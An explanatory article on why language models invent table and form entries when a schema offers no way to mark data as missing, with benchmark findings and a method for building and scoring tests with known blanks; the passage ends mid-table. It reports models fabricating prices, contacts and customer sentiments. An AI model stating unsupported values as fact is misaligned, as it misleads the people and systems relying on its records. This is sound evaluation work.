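# Template completion pressure: why language models invent entries in tables and forms, and how to test for it

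## What happens when a model fills a form it has no data for

Empty slots in a template tend to make a language model produce entries that the source text does not support. This effect is called template completion pressure. A template here is any fixed layout the output must follow, such as a table, a form, a numbered list or a machine-readable description of fields. The problem mostly affects people who use language models to copy facts from invoices, emails, insurance claims or meeting notes into a database.

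A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, active in April 2026, describes a team testing GPT-5.2 as an invoice reader. The team told the model to extract data from the input and to "leave all fields at their default values" if it could find nothing meaningful. When they sent it empty or meaningless input, the model filled in the record with nonsensical or made-up values.

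This is an anecdote based on a screenshot from OpenAI's browser-based test page, and the same team could not reproduce the result when they called the model from their own code through the API. Part of the record may even have followed the instructions. Another forum member pointed out that the output contained 1970, a common default for dates because many computer systems count time from that year. A default value is a harder explanation to apply to the email address field, which held something that was not an email address.

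Users posted similar complaints in threads active on the OpenAI Developer Community forum between September and November 2026. One user wrote that a model "keeps inventing timestamps" for video chapters, and another asked how to extract immigration deadlines "without inventing dates". These complaints don't show how often models invent entries. Usman (2026) noted that practitioners had long warned against forcing a model to fill a field when the data do not exist, but that the warning had "remained an anecdote". Usman built *PhantomFill*, a benchmark published in July 2026, to test it under controlled conditions.

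### Three suppliers and five rows

A small made-up case shows what can go wrong. An office manager has this note:

> Three paper suppliers have answered. Kettering Paper want £14.20 a box and deliver from their Leeds depot in two days. Their contact is Joan Pike. Dunmore Supplies quoted £13.75. Orrell's have plenty in stock but haven't given a price yet.

The manager gives the note to a language model, along with an empty five-row table with columns for supplier, price and contact, and writes: "Fill in the table. Do not add information." The table has fifteen cells. The note supports six of them: three names, two prices and one contact. An honest result looks like this:

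| Row | Supplier | Price per box | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettering Paper | £14.20 | Joan Pike |
| 2 | Dunmore Supplies | £13.75 | not stated |
| 3 | Orrell's | not stated | not stated |
| 4 | | | |
| 5 | | | |

A typical bad one looks like this:

| Row | Supplier | Price per box | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettering Paper | £14.20 | Joan Pike |
| 2 | Dunmore Supplies | £13.75 | Sales desk, 0113 496 0142 |
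| 3 | Orrell's | £13.95 | Paul Orrell |
| 4 | Leeds depot | £14.00 | Depot manager |
| 5 | Calder Vale Paper | £14.50 | Sarah Webb |

Nine cells in the bad table are invented entries, meaning they state something specific that the source gives no evidence for. These entries are plausible. The price for Orrell's falls between the two real quotes, its contact's surname is Orrell, and the telephone number for Dunmore starts with the Leeds area code. A reader who has only the table cannot tell these nine cells from the six good ones.

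Row 4 differs a little because the words "Leeds depot" do occur in the note, but the depot belongs to Kettering and is not a supplier. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) print a real output of this sort, which they picked to illustrate the pattern. They gave Qwen3.5-9B an email containing one request and a form whose list required at least three items. The model returned the request, then a neighbouring sentence that asks for nothing, then the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

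If the manager wants five full rows, the two halves of the instruction conflict, because the note names only three suppliers. Barali and Paudel had to settle the same conflict before scoring anything. They decided that a correct output lists the true items and stops, or marks the list as short with a placeholder or a remark. They argue that a short list is still correct data, while a padded list is wrong even though it passes every format check.

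### Tokens, prompts and schemas

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and the software picks one. The prompt is the text the model starts with, which here is the note, the empty table and the instruction.

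What the model has already written therefore shapes what comes next. Once row 4 has a company name and a price, the model is more likely to continue with a person's name than with a statement that the whole row has no basis. A commenter in the GPT-5.2 thread explained the invoice record similarly, suggesting that once the model has started on the invoice number, each completed field makes a plausible value in the next one more likely. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the thread tested it.

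A table works for a person reading a chat, but software usually expects JSON, a text format in which a record, called an object, is a set of named fields between braces. The accurate record for Dunmore would be `{"supplier": "Dunmore Supplies", "price": 13.75, "contact": null}`, where `null` is an explicit empty value.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in which each field has a name, a type and a plain-language description, and one schema serves all documents of a kind. A company, for example, uses a single invoice schema for every vendor. The schema's writer therefore chooses the fields before seeing the document, and some documents will lack data for some of them. *ExtractBench* requires those fields to be returned as null.

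Whether a model can leave a field empty when it has no data depends on how the schema defines the field. A required field must appear for the output to be valid, but if the field is also nullable, its value can be null. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives an example schema for action items in meeting notes. Each item must include a description, a due date and an owner, but only the due date and owner may be null if the notes do not give them.

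If the supplier schema requires the price to be a number and doesn't allow null, the entry for Orrell's must contain a number. "Not stated" is invalid because it is text. Zero is valid, but a program that reads the record later will treat the paper as free.

A closed-list field, which programmers call an enum, accepts only values from a fixed list. If the supplier table had a stock column that allowed only "in stock" and "sold out", the model would have to choose one for Dunmore, even though the note doesn't mention Dunmore's stock. Adding "unknown" to the list would fix this. An escape value is an allowed value, such as "unknown" or null, that means the information is missing. Free-text fields are less restrictive because the model can write "not stated" even if the designer never thought of it.

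Placeholders include "N/A", "#" and "John Doe". "N/A" is harmless in a column people read, but "John Doe" in a contact column or 1970 in a date column can be mistaken for real data.

### From a request to an enforced format

Barali and Paudel compare three levels of strictness in how a developer can require a format. The office manager's table is an example of the least strict level, where the layout is requested in words. The model can still stop after Orrell's or add a sentence under the table about the missing price.

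A developer can also paste a schema into the prompt. The schema is then only part of the input text, so the model may still return three rows when the schema requires at least five, or answer in prose. Software that checks outputs against the schema will reject either format violation, and the program that needs the data will receive nothing.

The strongest demand is constrained decoding, in which software works out after every token which tokens the schema allows next and cuts the probability of all the others to practically zero. OpenAI gives the example of a schema with a single numeric field called "value". The model can begin with an opening brace, but it cannot write a second one after the first letters of "value". In the supplier example, the software applies the schema without using the note. After `"price":`, the model can write a digit, or null if the field is nullable, but it cannot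 write "not stated" or stop to explain that Orrell's has yet to quote. If the schema enforces a minimum of five rows, the model cannot close the list after the third.

Services differ in which rules they enforce. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the guide to the equivalent feature for its Claude models, lists 0 and 1 as the only supported minimum list lengths, so a prompt could request the five-row minimum there, but the service would not enforce it.

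Researchers can separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and changing the decoder. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) does this for reasoning and writing tasks, measuring harm as lower accuracy and weaker prose.

### Declining to answer inside a form

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the information is not available. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum from outright refusal to expressions of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark built around questions a model should not answer directly, counts both "I don't know" and a reply that points out what is wrong with the question as abstention. It does not count a reply that answers the question as written without adequate caveats.

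These definitions fit conversation, where the model can put such a sentence anywhere. Usman objects that the existing abstention benchmarks all let the model answer in prose. In the supplier table, the model should answer in six cells and abstain in nine, and each of those nine needs a permitted way to abstain. A required number field that doesn't accept null has none, and neither does a closed list without an option such as "unknown". If the decoder also enforces the schema, the model cannot refuse the whole form and explain why. OpenAI's service has a separate channel for refusals, but it is meant for unsafe requests, not for missing data such as a telephone number.

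### What OpenAI guarantees

Structured Outputs is OpenAI's name for schema enforcement in its API. In its guide to the feature, OpenAI promises that developers don't need to worry about the model omitting a required key (the name of a field) or "hallucinating an invalid enum value". Hallucinating means stating something false or unsupported as if it were fact.

Restricting a column to a fixed list of values controls the format of an entry but doesn't make it true. If the stock column allows only "in stock" and "sold out", the model cannot enter "maybe", but it can still enter "in stock" when nobody has asked the supplier.

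OpenAI reports in its launch post that GPT-4o matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests with Structured Outputs on, up from 93% with training alone, but warns that the values inside the JSON may still be wrong. Its guide adds that the model will always try to adhere to the schema, "which can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated", as an empty invoice would be. Google's *Structured outputs*, the guide for its Gemini models, likewise promises syntactically correct JSON and tells developers to validate the values themselves.

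OpenAI's guide also seems to contain an accidental illustration. Its Python sample for reading research papers supplies text about "Attention Is All You Need", a well-known paper on neural networks, but the example response below it describes a paper on interstellar navigation by Dr. Stella Voyager, Dr. Nova Star and Dr. Lyra Hunter. The response matches the schema, though it is probably left over from an older version of the page rather than a model's answer to that text.

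The supplier table with invented entries can pass format checks that the accurate one fails. It has five rows, each with a name, a price and a contact. The accurate table fails if the price must be a number or the list must have five entries. A developer who looks only at validation errors will conclude that the accurate output is the faulty one.

### Names in the literature

"Template completion pressure" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Usman calls the behaviour coerced fabrication, in which the model asserts concrete values for fields that cannot be filled from the input, when the form has no escape value. The price of £13.95 for Orrell's would be an example if the form required a number in the price field. Zhang and colleagues use the term over-extraction for inventing a value for a blank field, and they call it the characteristic failure on dense forms. An unrelated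 benchmark from Contextual AI, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), labels the same error hallucination and contrasts it with omission, where the model leaves out a value that the document contains.

Research on function calls has another name for this problem, parameter hallucination. A model makes a function call to have another program do something, such as place an order with Dunmore. The call's arguments, or parameters, are slots to fill, like those in a form. *CONFETTI*, an Amazon benchmark by Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), measures parameter hallucination by having a second language model list the arguments that have no basis in the conversation. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses the same term for invented IDs, names, timestamps and web addresses that an agent presents as true.

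Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, prefer the term "ungrounded parameters". In their example, a user writes only "I want to fly to Sydney". If the model books a flight for a particular day, the date is ungrounded even if the guess is right.

Usman's coerced fabrication rate is a share of whole outputs, while Alkhouli and colleagues count individual arguments, so percentages from the two studies cannot be compared without conversion.

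## How to tell an invented entry from an ordinary factual error

A wrong cell in a filled table can come from a copying slip, from something false the model picked up in training, or from no information at all. The repairs differ. A sharper scan may cure misread digits, but it won't stop a model from naming a contact for a supplier who gave none. Four questions, asked in order about a single cell, sort most cases:

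1. Does the source contain the information this cell asks for?
2. If so, does the entry match it?
3. If not, is the entry a blank, a placeholder, an inference from something the source does contain, or a specific claim with no basis?
4. Would the same model have answered "not stated" to the same question in prose?

The table below lists the possible outcomes for the paper suppliers' note. Two of the examples need extra columns, one for the cost of ten boxes and one for the depot's county.

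| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong copy | The source has the value and the entry garbles it | £12.40 for Kettering, who want £14.20 |
| Omission | The source has the value and the cell is empty | No price for Dunmore |
| Wrong slot | A real value from the source sits in the wrong cell | Joan Pike as Dunmore's contact |
| False belief about the world | The cell needs outside knowledge and the model's is wrong | Lancashire as the county of the Leeds depot |
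| Honest blank | The source is silent and the cell shows it | "Not stated" for Orrell's price |
| Agreed placeholder | A filler whose meaning the reader knows | "#" for Orrell's contact, because the manager asked for "#" |
| Realistic-looking placeholder | A filler that could pass for data | "John Doe" for Orrell's contact |
| Justified inference | The entry follows from the source | £142 for ten boxes from Kettering |
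| Unsupported inference | The entry is a guess from a clue that doesn't settle the matter | "Mr Orrell" as the contact, from the firm's name |
| Invented cell | A specific claim with no basis in the source | £13.95 for Orrell's |
| Invented row | A whole record with no basis in the source | Calder Vale Paper, its price and its contact |

Some entries need more than one label. In the bad table, "Leeds depot" is a real phrase in the wrong slot, and the £14.00 beside it is invented.

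### Errors that only look like inventions

The first question is whether the source gives a value for the cell. The note gives no contact for Dunmore, but "Joan Pike" occurs elsewhere in it, so a checker who looks only at Dunmore's row will take the name for an invention. Searching the whole source for the value usually shows whether it was invented or misplaced, though this works less well for short values, since a "2" will turn up somewhere in most documents. Zhang and colleagues explain that misplaced values are common on dense forms because these repeat dates, amounts and identifiers in the same format. Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, call them "misfielded values" and count them among the less studied of their 35 types of database error.

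An entry can also be true but unsupported. If the model correctly writes "West Yorkshire" for the depot's county, it has added a fact that the note doesn't contain. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate two criteria that testers often confuse. An answer fails reference faithfulness if any claim lacks support in the reference text, but it fails factual correctness only if a claim is false or contradicts the reference. They compared automatic labels with human judgements of factual correctness on 900 question-and-answer pairs. Most of the AI judges they tried agreed better with people when prompted to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

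That result concerns general knowledge questions. For tasks tied to a given text, such as summaries, Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness to that text as the usual aim. It is also the right aim for a form that comes with the instruction "do not add information", so a checker can't clear an entry by looking it up elsewhere.

### Present, null and missing

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, built by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, automates the comparison between source and entry. Annotators write the correct record for each document by hand. A program then labels each field, in both that record and the model's output, as present (it holds a value), null (it is explicitly empty) or missing (it does not appear).

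Dunmore's correct record has a price of 13.75 and a null contact. If the output has no price field, the error is an omission. If the output has a telephone number where the correct record has null, the error is a hallucination. If both records hold a value, the program compares them using that field's rule, perhaps an exact match for an order number and a small tolerance for an amount. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission from hallucination because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination may pass false information to whatever reads the record next.

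Zhang and colleagues score a missing field as null, so a record for Orrell's with no price field earns the same credit as one with `"price": null`. This is reasonable for scoring values, but it hides a difference that helps in tracing faults. A null is an answer, whereas a missing field may only mean that the output broke off early. A null can also be wrong, because putting it in place of Dunmore's £13.75 loses the price just as leaving out the field does.

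The three states don't always separate invented entries from other kinds. Joan Pike in Dunmore's contact field counts as a hallucination because the correct record has null there, although the model only misplaced her. Fillers cause more trouble. "Paul Orrell", "#" and "not stated" are all text, so they all make the field present, and a scorer that applies the rule literally will mark even "not stated" as a hallucination. Ferguson and colleagues prompted the model to extract "all the required information" and return only valid JSON, but didn't specify how to handle a blank. Unless the schema supplies a rule, the model has to guess which way of marking a blank the scorer will accept.

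### When a filler is harmless

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, went the other way and wrote a rule for almost every kind of blank. *SO-Bench* is Apple's test of how well models turn images, such as screenshots, documents and charts, into JSON. Its prompt covers required fields whose value the model cannot find in the image:

- If the schema gives a default, use it.
- In a closed-list field, enter the first value on the list.
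- In a text field, enter "#", repeated as often as the minimum length demands.
- In a number field, enter 0, or the lowest permitted value if there is a minimum.
- In a true-or-false field, enter false.
- In a date field, enter 1970-01-01.
- If a list has a minimum length, return exactly that many items and fill them by the same rules.

In Feng and colleagues' test, the prompt allows null in a text field only if the schema does, and it also includes the instruction "Never hallucinate values". These rules don't contradict each other, because Feng and colleagues also used them to produce the reference answers. The correct entry is therefore "#" for an unknown contact and 1970-01-01 for an undated invoice.

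A filler like this is harmless as long as everyone who uses the data knows the rule. It becomes a problem when the table is shared without the rule. A colleague who finds "#" in the contact column will probably ask what it means, but a program will treat a price of 0 or a date in 1970 as real.

Knowing the filler rule isn't always enough to identify an invented entry. If the stock column is required and allows only "in stock" and "sold out", *SO-Bench*'s rule gives Dunmore "in stock" because that value comes first. Orrell's also gets "in stock", but because the note reports plenty of it. The two cells are identical, so nobody can tell the fact from the filler without checking the note. A safe filler must therefore be a value that could never be true in that column. "#" works for a contact. Zero works for the price of a box of paper but not for a number of complaints, and "false" works almost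 nowhere.

Databases had this problem long before language models. People who don't want to give their birth date on a web form often pick January 1, the first choice in each menu, so the database ends up with too many January 1 birthdays. Bhadauria and colleagues distinguish explicit missing values, which a database stores as null, from "disguised" ones such as "Unknown" or -99.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy measures in *SO-Bench* mostly capture recall, meaning how much of the reference answer the model reproduces. A model that fills in many additional fields can still score well, so a high score is weak evidence that it leaves optional fields blank.

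### Inference or invention?

Some entries appear nowhere in the source but follow from it. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) gives the example of a woman who celebrated her 20th birthday on June 15, 2010. A form asking for her date of birth should get June 15, 1990. A practical test is to look for a situation in which everything in the source is true but the entry is false. No such situation exists for the birth date, but "Mr Orrell" could be false because the family may have sold the firm years ago.

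A support ticket from Usman's *PhantomFill* is a harder case. The ticket shows high priority and three prior contacts, but it has only a notice that the call was not transcribed in place of the customer's words. The form required the customer's sentiment, chosen from a closed list with no option for missing information. GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated". It chose a specific sentiment in all 20 trials with tickets of this kind, and Usman counts every one as a fabrication.

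"Frustrated" could reasonably be called an inference. Someone who has already contacted a company three times about an urgent problem is probably unhappy, and an experienced support agent would guess the same. People also readily read feelings into texts. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, asked people to sort statements that models had drawn from short texts into factual, deducible and wrong. When the texts described social situations, people rejected only 1.5% of the statements from GPT-4o mini, far fewer than the model itself rejected.

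The same study also gives some support to the other side. With shorter, more factual texts, people rejected 14.9% of GPT-4o mini's statements. The gap between the social and factual texts may partly reflect who was judging, since students judged the social texts and paid online workers judged the factual ones. There were also only 15 texts of each kind. Still, a ticket with a priority code and a contact count is closer to a bare factual text than to a story about people. The priority might reflect the customer's subscription plan, and the earlier contacts might have been friendly. GPT-5.5's records also support this side, because it wrote in the free-text field for a customer quote that no quote was available.

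The entry can mislead even if the guess is usually right. An analyst who later asks whether high-priority customers are more frustrated will find that they are, because the model filled in frustration based on priority.

Whether "frustrated" is an invention depends on the wording of the task. If the field asks for "the mood the customer expressed" and the ticket doesn't record one, "frustrated" is an invention. If it asks for "the customer's likely mood, estimated from the ticket data", the same word is a permitted inference, and a reader of the column knows to treat it as an estimate. A bare field name such as "customer_sentiment" could mean either. When Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, they blamed the schema if a field had more than one defensible reading, and rewrote the field's description until repeated runs agreed. If the form's author hasn't clarified the field, "frustrated"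 is better treated as an invention, because people who use a database normally take its entries as records of something that happened.

*AtlasNLP* (2026), a project that catalogues language datasets, uses a strict prompt to extract details from research papers. The prompt forbids guessing and any inference beyond the available evidence. The model must write "Not stated" for unsupported fields and back every other entry with a page number and a quotation of up to 20 words. The quotation lets a reviewer judge an inference, for example when a model offers "priority: high" as evidence of frustration, but it doesn't prove that the inference is sound.

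Careful wording won't remove every dispute. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked annotators, most of them specialists, to mark unsupported content in summaries. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.748 on the clearly good and clearly bad summaries, but fell to 0.58 when the scoring included a "questionable" class. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary cases should be easier.

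### Asking the same model in prose

Comparing an entry with the source shows whether it was invented, but not whether the form contributed to the invention. To find that out, a tester can give the same model the same note and ask in ordinary prose how much Orrell's charges.

A model that misread Kettering's £14.20 as £12.40 will probably repeat the mistake in prose, and one that places Leeds in Lancashire will do so in a sentence as readily as in a table, because these errors come from what the model took from the page or from its training. When the form leads the model to invent an entry, the model puts £13.95 in the table as Orrell's price but says in prose that Orrell's haven't given one. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 invented sentiments in a required field but almost always declined to invent them in prose.

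Other researchers also separate errors from gaps in knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests separately for values that a model makes up when a supplied document lacks them, because an older classification by cause (missing facts, outdated knowledge, faulty reasoning) doesn't cover them. *HACK* (2025) studies cases where a model answers wrongly despite demonstrably having the right information. One of its prompts describes two students preparing for a test and includes the advice that guessing is better than leaving a question unanswered. A required field puts similar pressure on the model to guess.

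If the model also invents a price in prose, the table entry is still invented, but the form is not its only cause, so adding an "unknown" option may not be enough. Many of the models Usman tested, especially the smaller ones, also made things up in prose.

A single prose answer is also weak evidence, since the model may answer differently if the question is reworded. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose re-asking a question in equivalent wordings that add no hints. If any version gets the correct answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible to the model and attribute the original error to the wording. Labels based on about ten wordings agreed well with labels based on thirty. Their questions were about general facts, not blank cells, so ten is only a starting point for forms, where the correct answer to a blank is "not stated". Their labels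 also depend on the wordings tried, since an eleventh may get the right answer after ten have failed.

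## How to build and score a test with known blanks

To measure how often forms cause models to invent entries, a tester needs inputs with known blanks, which are slots that should stay empty because the tester left out the evidence for them. The tester runs the same inputs through several formats and counts the invented entries in each. Asking one model about one cell in prose can suggest that a form caused an invention, but it can't show how common this is. The procedure below mostly follows the design of Usman's *PhantomFill*.

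### Write each blank and its twin

Suppose the office manager's firm wants to test a model before trusting it with the supplier table. A tester writes 40 notes like the manager's, each about its own three suppliers, and leaves one price out of each. Any figure the model enters for that price is invented, so the right answer is not in dispute. Each note also has a twin that is identical except for one added sentence giving the missing price, such as "Orrell's want £13.90 a box". Without the twins, a model that left every price blank would get a perfect score.

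Usman wrote two sets of inputs. The first has 40 social media posts on subjects such as finance and parenting. In the blank version, the model sees the post and its like and reply counts, but not the replies, and has to describe how people reacted. In the twin, it also sees three replies that take the same side. The second set has 20 support tickets like the one in the "frustrated" example, and their twins include a transcript of the call. A program generates both sets from templates, so a tester who suspects that a model saw the items in training can produce new ones.

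Leaving out the sentence that states a value doesn't always remove the evidence for it. If a note omits Orrell's price per box but gives the total for ten boxes, the price can be calculated, so it isn't a true blank. *AbstentionBench* rejected one set of web search questions because many of them could be answered without the passage that was supposed to contain the answer.

De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, asked language models to rate speakers' pain from transcripts, and tested whether the transcripts contained any evidence of it. The speakers had read neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. A simple classifier trained to tell pain from no pain scored 0.489 on the transcripts and 0.622 on the audio of the same recordings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent of a twin was a recording in which the speaker stated the pain as a number.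 All seven models copied that number correctly at least 93.9% of the time, so the models could read a transcript when it contained an answer.

A similar check would help with the support tickets. If a simple program can predict the customer's mood in the twins from the priority code and the number of earlier contacts, "frustrated" is a guess with some support. To make the mood a true blank, the generator has to assign moods to the transcripts independently of those fields.

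### Change the format and nothing else

*AbstentionBench* also pairs questions that a model should answer and questions that it shouldn't. It covers 20 datasets and six reasons not to answer: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may be out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. Some of the pairs consist of a maths or science problem and a copy with everything before the final question deleted. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a run on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, 44.7% of which had no proper answer.

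Some of these questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, but the model can still reply in prose, and a second model classifies whether the reply is an abstention. Since the benchmark never varies the answer format, a good score doesn't show that the model would leave a price field blank.

Usman's ladder keeps the input and the question the same and changes only the format of the answer. The right-hand column shows the ladder adapted to the supplier notes.

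| Rung | Format in *PhantomFill* | Format for the missing price |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Two to four sentences | A short written answer |
| Schema with escape values | JSON in which closed-list fields accept "insufficient_evidence" and other fields accept null | `price` is a number or null |
| Schema with required fields | JSON with a sentiment from a closed list, a list with a minimum length and a quote | `price` is a number |
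| Enforced decoding | Either schema, with software that blocks any token the schema forbids | Either schema, enforced |

Comparing prose with the required-fields schema measures the whole effect of the form. Both schemas require JSON, but only one lets the model mark information as missing, so comparing them shows how much of that effect comes from lacking this option.

When a prompt only asks for JSON, the model can still refuse in prose, so a high invention rate might only measure how readily the model complies. Usman added enforced decoding to answer this objection. A tester who does the same needs a setting that enforces the schema. According to OpenAI's guide, Structured Outputs does this, but the older JSON mode only guarantees valid JSON.

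Enforcement can also make a model return empty output, which a careless scorer could record as correct blanks. One small Gemma model returned empty output in 35 of 40 enforced trials. It did the same on the twins, where a full answer was correct. Usman concluded that the model and the decoder were incompatible and excluded the model from the enforced results.

### Cross the format with the instruction

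The ladder alone doesn't show whether a sentence in the prompt would stop the inventions. To test this, the tester runs every format with each of three instructions:

- no instruction about missing data
- a negative instruction, "Do not add information"
- a positive instruction, "If the note doesn't give a value, write 'not stated'"

With four formats, three instructions, 40 notes and their 40 twins, the test needs 960 outputs per model. Using both schemas under enforcement raises this to 1,200.

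The negative and positive wordings of the instruction need separate runs. Usman's instruction forbade the model to infer sentiment and also required it to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. If a combined instruction like this works, we can't tell which part was responsible. Usman also measured the instruction's effect in prose using an earlier version of the task, so the prose and JSON results aren't strictly comparable.

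Some combinations are contradictory, such as the "not stated" instruction with a required number field. This one is still worth testing when the format is requested in the prompt but not enforced, because it can easily happen when one team edits the prompt and another edits the schema. Under enforced decoding, the model can't write "not stated", so an invented number isn't evidence of whether it would follow the instruction. For fields that accept null, the positive wording should specify null.

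A test needs more than one wording of each instruction, because a result from one wording may not hold for another. De and Pavuluri used three wordings to tell models that a physician needed a pain rating immediately. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the neutral transcripts under one wording and 100% under another.

### Score the outputs

For JSON, a short program can do the scoring:

1. Check the output against the schema. If it fails, record a format violation.
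2. Look up the known blank. If it holds null or another escape value agreed in advance, record an escape.
3. If it holds anything else, record an invention.
4. On a twin, compare the entry with the correct value, and record a false blank if the model left it empty or used an escape value.

The program also has to recognise blanks written out in text fields, such as "no quote available". A wrong price on a twin is an ordinary error and needs its own count. These records give four rates:

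- The **coerced fabrication rate** is the share of outputs that state concrete values for known blanks when the form offers no escape value.
- The **escape utilization rate** is the share of outputs that use the escape value for known blanks when the form offers one.
- The **format violation rate** is the share of outputs that break the required format.
- The **false-blank rate** is the share of twin outputs that leave a slot blank although the source fills it.

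Usman calculates escape utilization as one minus the invention rate on the schema with escape values. That formula counts a broken output as a use of the escape value. If a model invents a price in 24 of 40 outputs, uses null in 10 and breaks the format in 6, the formula gives 40%, although the model used null in only 25% of outputs. Counting the outputs that use the escape value avoids this error.

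The number of blanks in a form also affects any rate calculated over whole outputs. If a model had a 20% chance of inventing an entry for each of nine blank cells, independently of the others, about 87% of its tables would contain at least one invented entry. Using one known blank per note keeps the rate easy to interpret.

A single rate can make a useless model look good. The models in this table are made up:

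| Made-up model | Coerced fabrication | Escape utilization | Format violations | False blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills every slot | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses null wherever the form allows it | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers every form in prose | 0% | 0% | 100% | no valid output |
| Uses null only for known blanks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model that writes prose has the best coerced fabrication rate but produces no usable output, a loss Usman calls the refusal tax. The model in the last row would work well with a better schema, while another returns null for prices the note plainly states. Only the false-blank rate distinguishes these two models.

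A tester needs to decide how to count blanks before seeing the results, because the choice can change a model's score. *SURE-Tagger* (2026), which tests models that describe audio in structured fields, reports that Qwen-Omni-Captioner returned null for 87% of the structured slots that counted towards its score. Excluding those nulls and two fields the model never filled raised its score from 52.70 to 63.62.

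*Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in models that read images, uses the harmonic mean as its main score on two benchmarks. The harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on blanks and its accuracy on twins is zero if either accuracy is zero, so a model can't score well by leaving everything blank. This score doesn't show which kind of error the model makes, and it leaves out format violations unless the scorer counts them as failures.

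### Check the judge

Code can't reliably score the prose answers because a model can decline in too many ways, so Usman used a language model as the judge for that rung only. A judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement, which happens when most answers fall into one class, so the 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. Usman also checked the judge against a stronger model and the twins, but not against human labels.

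*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) gives a better scoring method to copy. Code recognises a bare "I don't know", and a judge handles only the unclear cases. The judge agreed with human labels on all 40 responses in a sample balanced across models, subjects and methods. The researchers then picked 20 harder responses, mostly with wording such as "unknown" or "undocumented", and the judge agreed with the human labels on 95% of them.

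The judge should get a narrow question, such as "Does this answer state a price for Orrell's?", and shouldn't know which answer the tester expects. The judge in *AbstentionBench* matched human labels 88% of the time, but its prompt includes the label for whether the model should abstain. The prompt also includes a warning that this label may be unreliable, but the label could still influence the verdict.

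Even a fairly good judge distorts low rates. Suppose it catches 90% of inventions and correctly clears 90% of honest answers. If the model really invents a price in 5% of its answers, the judge will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

`true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

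Sensitivity is the share of inventions the judge catches, and specificity is the share of honest answers it clears. Here the formula gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, which is 5% again. The tester has to estimate both shares from human-labelled answers, which can take many labels. In one example with shares of 90% and 70%, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to get a range narrower than 10 points.

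The judge may also be better at judging some kinds of answers than others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that applying the same correction to both models can reverse which appears better. The same could happen when comparing two formats or two instructions, so each format or instruction needs its own sample of human labels.

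### A worked example

The counts below are made up. Each cell gives the number of invented prices in 40 outputs, one for each note with a missing price.

| | No instruction | "Do not add information" | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 16 of 40 (40%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 35 points |
| Table with a required number for the price | 40 of 40 (100%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 5 points |

In the other two table outputs, the model wrote "not given" in the price column. This is accurate but breaks the schema, so the instruction also raised the format violation rate from 0% to 5%.

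The instruction's effect is 35 points in prose and 5 points in the table, a difference of 30 points. A tester who tried the instruction only in prose would have expected it to work in the table too.

Another 40 notes would give slightly different counts, so each rate needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula, `p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)`, fails badly for 40 of 40 because it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small tests in which, even with 100 trials, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

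For an observed rate `p` in `n` trials, with `z` = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

When every trial produces an invention, the lower limit simplifies to `n / (n + 3.84)`. For 40 trials that is 40 / 43.84, or 91%. A model with a true rate of 91% would produce 40 inventions in a row in about one in 40 experiments, and a model with a true rate of 95% would do so in about one in eight.

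The intervals for the made-up counts are:

| Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
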